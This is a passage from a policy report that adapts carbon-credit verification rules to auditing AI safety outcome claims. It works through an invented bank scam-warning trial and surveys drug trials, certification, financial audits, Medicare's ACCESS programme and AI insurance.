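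A school or hospital also couldn't learn from permits whether the product it bought works. Permits limit the computing power used to train the most powerful models, but a weapons scanner may use very little computing power and still fail. Not all proposals to apply cap-and-trade to AI are about safety, either. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), for example, aims at efficiency and sustainability.

### Trust offsets

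An undated web page, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, comes closer to soil crediting. It proposes that each organisation have a budget for "delegation risk", the harm it risks by handing work to AI systems, measured in dollars a month. The page lists several mechanisms borrowed from climate policy, including "trust offsets", which would let an organisation whose AI exceeded its budget compensate by paying for safety measures elsewhere.

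The page raises doubts about additionality, permanence and verification. It leaves out leakage, although fraudsters blocked at one bank may simply move to another.

Measuring the risk in dollars may not fully solve the lack of a common unit, because the estimate depends on expert judgement and subjective assessments, according to the page itself. Whoever picks the assumptions therefore has a lot of influence over how large an offset the organisation needs.

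A trust offset could also pass every test used for soil carbon credits and still be unfair. Suppose a lender uses a risky AI system that is likely to cost its borrowers $1 million in wrongful refusals. The lender pays for safety checks at a hospital that spare patients $1 million of harm, and an auditor confirms that the gain is additional, lasting and free of leakage. The borrowers are still worse off, and the money would be better spent on fixing the lending system.

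### Drug trials, product certification and financial audits

Auditors could also borrow from industries other than carbon. The three obvious candidates each answer a different question.

| Model | What the checker establishes | Baseline | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil credit | The project stored more carbon than the field would have without it | Estimated | Later checks, with a buffer for losses |
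| Drug trial | Patients did better with the drug than without it | Usually a randomised comparison group | Doctors and companies report side effects |
| Product certification | The product meets a standard | None | Spot checks and recalls |
| Financial audit | The company's accounts fairly reflect its finances | None | A new audit each year |

When a vendor can randomise, the drug trial is a better model than the soil credit for testing claims about outcomes. A trial measures the baseline instead of estimating it, and the company has to specify the patients, dose and result it is testing. However, trial patients often stand to benefit from the risk they take, whereas pedestrians near a robotaxi seldom do.

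Regulators keep watching a drug after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, by the rule of three. AI products need the same follow-up, but unlike a pill, a chatbot may change from one year to the next. If a trial took several years, the model it tested would often be out of use by the end. Drug trials also mostly measure what happens to the participants, so they would miss fraud or violence that moved elsewhere, which a soil auditor would at least have to consider.

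Product certification suits control claims, such as a promise that a scanner detects a certain type of knife, because such claims need no baseline. Brundage and colleagues report that the certification mark of UL, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, makers of many ordinary products declare compliance themselves, but they must test against common standards, keep the records and accept legal responsibility. An accredited outside body must check high-risk products, and regulators can order recalls.

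The main weakness of self-declaration is that the manufacturer may be in a hurry. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% said they felt undue pressure from management.

Certification also struggles with products that the standards didn't anticipate, because a vendor can truthfully say that its product meets every applicable standard when few standards apply. Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with its Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The company certified that the cars met all applicable federal safety standards. On the day service began, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into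 the evidence behind that certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry will consider how far Tesla relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable.

The regulator plans to combine certification with outcome data. An entry on the website of OMB, the White House budget office, describes a proposed rule on automated driving. The regulator expects to require repeatable tests of how the systems behave, and to choose measures that predict and track safety outcomes. A scanner vendor could work under similar rules, with a laboratory test before sale and injury records collected from many schools afterwards.

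Financial auditing is the best model for checking what a company says about itself. Accountants examine confidential records, test the company's internal controls and tell the public whether the published accounts are credible. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating an AI company's system card like published accounts and its safeguards like internal controls. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it reported, included the bad results and switched on the safeguards it described. Such an audit should catch decisions like Evolv's to publish the more flattering of two test reports.

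But financial audits don't supply a baseline, and they are weak at finding deliberate fraud. Investors often believe that an audit guarantees honest accounts, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, including consulting on work it would then have to audit. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors should either state openly that their audit doesn't cover certain kinds of deception or get much deeper access and do much deeper testing.

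## What would an audit of an AI safety claim look like if it followed the soil rules?

No registry certifies the harm that AI products prevent. The eight steps below adapt the soil rules to claims about outcomes, using one invented case as an example. They were devised for this report and are not a published standard.

A vendor sells banks AI software that checks payment details before a customer sends money and interrupts with a warning if they look like a scam. The vendor says that after one bank adopted the software, successful frauds fell from 40 to 28 per 10,000 customers in a year, a drop of 12.

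### The protocol

1. State the claim. The vendor names the population (the bank's personal customers), the harm (payments that customers made because a scammer deceived them), the comparison (the same app and fraud checks without the AI warning) and the period (one year). It also names the software version and the settings the bank will use.

2. Register the baseline in advance. Before the year begins, the bank picks 500,000 customers by lottery to get the warning and another 500,000 to go without it, as a holdout group. Both groups had 40 frauds per 10,000 the year before. The vendor files a plan with the auditor that fixes the definition of a fraud, the closing date and every calculation.

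3. Measure the outcomes. The auditor counts 1,400 frauds in the group with the warning and 1,700 in the holdout group, or 28 and 34 per 10,000. Customers who switched the warning off still count, because some customers will always do that. People who ignored a warning may be too embarrassed to report the fraud, so the auditor also checks a random sample of suspicious payments that nobody reported.

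4. Subtract the baseline. Frauds in the holdout group fell by 6 per 10,000 without the product, perhaps because the police shut down a call centre. The vendor can take credit only for the difference between the groups, which is also 6.

5. Deduct displacement. A scammer who runs into the warning may tell the victim to withdraw cash or pay from an account at another bank. Records from other banks and the police show 50 more frauds of this kind in the group with the warning than in the holdout group. That is 1 per 10,000, so the gain falls to 5.

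6. Use the cautious end of the uncertainty range. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the difference between the groups, is $\sqrt{1{,}400 + 1{,}700}\,/\,50 \approx 1.1$, because each group contains 50 lots of 10,000 customers. The auditor subtracts 1.28 standard errors, or 1.4. This gives the one-sided 90% lower bound, a figure that should fall below the true gain in nine audits out of ten.

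7. Set an expiry date. The finding lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the vendor replaces the underlying model. The bank keeps a smaller holdout group so that the auditor can renew the finding without starting again.

8. Publish the result with the auditor's terms. The report gives the counts for both groups, the registered plan and any departures from it. It also states who chose and paid the auditor and what the vendor withheld.

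| Step | Calculation | Frauds prevented per 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | 40 − 28 | 12 |
| After subtracting the baseline | 34 − 28 | 6 |
| After displacement | 6 − 1 | 5 |
| At the cautious end of the range | 5 − 1.4 | 3.6 |

The order of the last two deductions doesn't matter. Without displacement, the lower bound would be 4.6, and taking off 1 again leaves 3.6.

The audited gain is 30% of the headline figure. Among the 500,000 customers with the warning, the vendor could claim to have prevented at least 180 frauds, not the 600 its headline implied. As in the soil formula, the baseline causes the largest cut, 6 of the 8.4 points lost.

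The auditor should publish both the best estimate of 5 and the cautious figure of 3.6, because they suit different decisions. A bank that can add the warning cheaply should use the best estimate, since it loses little if the true gain is smaller. A bank that wants to drop another fraud check because it has the warning should use the cautious figure.

The second step matters because a developer who chooses the comparison late can choose a flattering one. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* combined six independent evaluations of 44 forest projects. Most of the projects reduced deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times more than the evaluations justified. The gap came from biased choices of comparison areas and from the developers' modelling, not from the data on forest cover.

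### What would change the answer

If frauds in the holdout group had fallen to 30 instead of 34, the difference between the groups would be 2. The other two deductions would leave nothing, so the auditor could not certify any gain.

The certified gain also depends on the size of the groups. With 50,000 customers in each and the same fraud rates, the standard error would be 3.5 and the certified gain 0.5. The product would be just as good, but the bank would have much weaker evidence that it works.

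Displacement is the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose the 50 extra frauds come from counts of 150 and 100. Allowing for chance in those counts lowers the result only slightly, to 3.5. Unrecorded frauds are a bigger problem. A survey would not find many of them, because even with 20,000 people in each group, a displacement of 1 per 10,000 would show up as only two extra victims. If the true displacement is 3 per 10,000, the certified gain falls to 1.6, and at 4.6 it disappears.

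Any frauds that move to customers in the holdout group count twice, like the frauds that moved between shops in the earlier example. If 1 fraud per 10,000 moved to that group and none moved anywhere else, the certified gain would be 2.6.

The 90% bound is a choice, and soil schemes set theirs differently. Australia's method credits an amount that the true gain has a 60% chance of exceeding. Verra uses about 67%. Gold Standard's *DEVRQ-172* (2026), a decision on an exception to its soil rules, is stricter when samples miss a precision target. It then requires the developer to use the low end of a 90% range for the project and the high end for the baseline. For the scam warning, where a low count is good, the same rule would mean assuming more frauds than the auditor counted in the group with the warning and fewer in the holdout group.

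| Rule | Certified gain for the scam warning | Chance that a product with no effect passes |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.7 | 40% |
| Verra | 4.5 | 33% |
| 90% lower bound | 3.6 | 10% |
| Gold Standard's stricter rule | 2.4 | 1% |

A lenient rule is easier to defend in a carbon market, where a buyer can spread its purchases over a hundred projects so that some of the errors cancel out. But a bank usually buys only one scam warning, and if it is useless, the bank's customers aren't helped by the good ones other banks bought.

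### Discount the claims or fix them?

*Embracing imperfection* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) argues that carbon accounting may always be imperfect, so markets should insure buyers against over-crediting as they already do against fire. Registries now deduct credits for uncertainty, often a flat 10% or less, and don't return them if the estimate later proves sound. The paper proposes issuing only the credits that the low end of the estimate supports, holding the rest in a buffer, and releasing them as the evidence improves. The buffer would also cover any credits already issued that a newer version of the protocol would not have granted. Under Verra's current soil rules, by contrast, a developer who corrects its model after new sampling changes only its future credits.

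An AI auditor could do the same with the scam warning, certifying a gain of 3.6 after the first year and more later. If the second year had the same results as the first, the standard error of the two-year average would fall to 0.8 and the certified gain would rise to 4.0. The vendor would have a reason to keep the trial running, and it could offer the bank a partial refund if a later audit found a smaller gain.

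Cabiyo works for Carbon Direct, a consultancy with an interest in the market's survival. But Cabiyo and Field also say that a market must deal with "deep systematic bias", meaning large errors in the same direction, before it uses buffers to cover uncertainty. Much of the market doesn't meet that condition.

California's forest offsets show what happens otherwise. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimated that the state had issued 30.0 million credits too many, while the buffer pool meant to cover fires and droughts held 24.6 million. Even the low end of the estimate, 20.5 million, would have used up 83% of the pool.

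A bigger discount doesn't solve this. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, a review by Probst and colleagues, estimated that 68% of credits for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 were real, compared with 11% for cookstoves. A buyer could compensate by retiring about 1.5 HFC-23 credits or 9 cookstove credits for each tonne. For Chinese wind farms, the review found no statistically significant reduction, so a buyer couldn't compensate by retiring more credits.

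The scam warning would have the same problem if vendors reported only before-and-after figures and the auditor took off 10%. A product with no effect would have shown a fall from 40 to 34, and the auditor would have credited it with 5.4, which is more than the best estimate of the working product's true gain. An auditor should therefore remove known bias by requiring a holdout group wherever feasible, and use the discount only for the remaining uncertainty.

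### An early test of outside assurance

Nobody appears to have run all eight steps on an AI product, but a team at Carnegie Mellon University has tried a broader kind of outside review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that covers how an organisation builds an AI system as well as what the system does. The reviewer interviews everyone from executives to users, collects data and documents, and grades each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

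They tried it on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a private company, which had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency decide who should get housing assistance. The researchers interviewed 11 people for one to two hours each and then asked six experts in AI auditing and governance what they thought of the process.

Even this modest effort revealed serious problems. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted evidence of how the system affected people, which an outcome claim needs, but had no way to get it.

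But the trials didn't test the hardest parts of the protocol. Kim and colleagues collected no data on how well either system performed and had no comparison group. They describe their evidence as exploratory and say a proper test would take years and assign organisations at random. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market in AI assurance, helped fund the work. The study provides decent evidence that outsiders can find management failures in a few days of interviews, but almost none on whether they can measure harm prevented.

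The experts also doubted that companies would volunteer for an outside review. One could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" doing so, arguing that internal teams know the business better. Others thought it would be easier to persuade companies to accept a process designed for one industry.

### Cost, ethics, gaming and secrecy

A small vendor would struggle to pay for the full protocol, and it may also have too few users to test. If its only customer is a credit union with 20,000 members, each group has 10,000 people and the expected counts are 28 and 34 frauds. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The vendor could pool results from many credit unions, or it could make a control claim instead, such as "our software flags 90% of the scam messages in this test set". That claim is cheaper to check, but the buyer learns less from it. Some small vendors with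 good products will never be able to prove that those products prevent harm, and banning the products for this reason would protect large vendors more than customers.

Leaving people without a safety feature is harder to defend. In the example, the holdout group suffered 300 more frauds than the group with the warning, and those victims lost money. The bank can defend this only while nobody knows whether the warning works or annoys customers into ignoring every alert. The plan should therefore specify when the bank will end the trial and give everyone the warning.

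The bank could also make the holdout group smaller. If 900,000 customers got the warning and 100,000 didn't, the holdout group would suffer about 60 extra frauds instead of 300. The estimate would be less precise, so the certified gain would fall from 3.6 to 2.5. The bank could refund the holdout group's losses too, as long as customers didn't know about the refund in advance and become careless.

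Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, accepts this trade in its ACCESS programme, which pays for care that relies heavily on technology. *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, may randomly assign "a small share" of people who try to enrol to a control group, where they keep all their regular care. If a health insurer can do this with patients who have diabetes or depression, a bank can probably justify it for a scam warning whose value is still unknown.

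Gaming is a bigger threat to the protocol than either of these. A vendor that tests ten unrelated harms at the 90% level has a 65% chance of finding at least one "gain" from a product that does nothing. It can also run several small trials and advertise the best. DETSI's simulations of Australia's soil method show how much small samples can inflate credits. On the patchiest land, where the real gain was 2 tonnes per hectare, projects that took only 9 samples earned credit for 3.5 tonnes on average. With 60 samples, the average fell to 2.0. The small-sample average was too high because imprecise measurement exaggerates both gains and losses, but the simulations assumed that a project showing a loss gets zero credit.

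Registration deals with much of this if the vendor has to name one main harm and register every trial, including failed ones. The buyer should choose the harm, because a vendor could pick one that its product happens to affect. A warning that stops hundreds of small shopping scams but misses the few that empty a pension would look good in a count of frauds. The bank should also ask for the total money lost, although that figure will be noisier because a few large losses can dominate it.

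Auditing an outcome claim puts fewer trade secrets at risk than auditing most other claims, so vendors have less reason to object. The auditor needs to know who had the warning and who lost money, and the bank holds both lists. The auditor doesn't need the model's code or training data, but does need the version number and settings. If the vendor keeps those secret, buyers can't tell which product the result describes. The case for secrecy is stronger for details of which scams the warning misses, because criminals would read the report. The auditor could give those details to banks and publish only the totals.

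### Who could require such an audit?

Public buyers can refuse to pay in full until they see results. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes a ten-year programme that comes close to this, scheduled to begin in July 2026. It covers services such as AI-guided exercise for chronic pain, supervised by a physiotherapist. Medicare withholds half of each year's payment until it has assessed the patients' health. To earn the full amount in the first year, a provider needs at least half of its patients to meet all their targets. If only 40% do, it earns 80% of the full amount.

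ACCESS also has something like a displacement deduction. Medicare cuts a provider's pay if more than 10% of its patients get certain substitute services elsewhere for the same condition. The rule is meant to avoid paying twice, but it also makes providers answer for care they don't deliver. Medicare will publish each provider's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Medicare's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* applies only until the end of 2027.

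The weak point is the baseline, which Medicare sets at each patient's own starting point. A provider can meet a target if a patient's blood pressure falls by 10 points, but people often enrol after an unusually high reading, and some of those readings would have fallen anyway. The control group can show whether ACCESS as a whole works, but the payment formula doesn't subtract the control group's improvement from each provider's results. ACCESS also pays for better health regardless of the technology used, and doesn't test claims about AI safety as such.

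Insurers have a different reason to ask for evidence, because they pay when a product they cover fails. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The voice AI company ElevenLabs has since got insurance through AIUC's certification, AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks.

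That is far quicker than a year-long trial because AIUC-1 mostly checks control claims, such as whether an agent leaks data or takes unauthorised actions. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, so it combines even more roles than a carbon registry does. Losses on products it has certified would give it a reason to be strict, but only about harm that leads to an insurance claim. If the law doesn't make the bank refund scam victims, their losses may never appear in the insurer's accounts.

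Regulators can offer market access in return for data. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the US Food and Drug Administration may agree not to enforce certain rules, including the need for authorisation before sale, for some digital health devices that providers use in ACCESS. In return, the manufacturer collects and reports data on how the device performs with real patients. Those patients must be told about the pilot and give their consent.

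Letting patients use a device while the evidence comes in is reasonable for a low-risk product if the FDA can stop its use quickly. The pilot's published terms don't mention a holdout group for each device, so a manufacturer could report that its patients improved without showing that the device caused the improvement. ACCESS's own control group would only partly help, because it tests the whole package of care.
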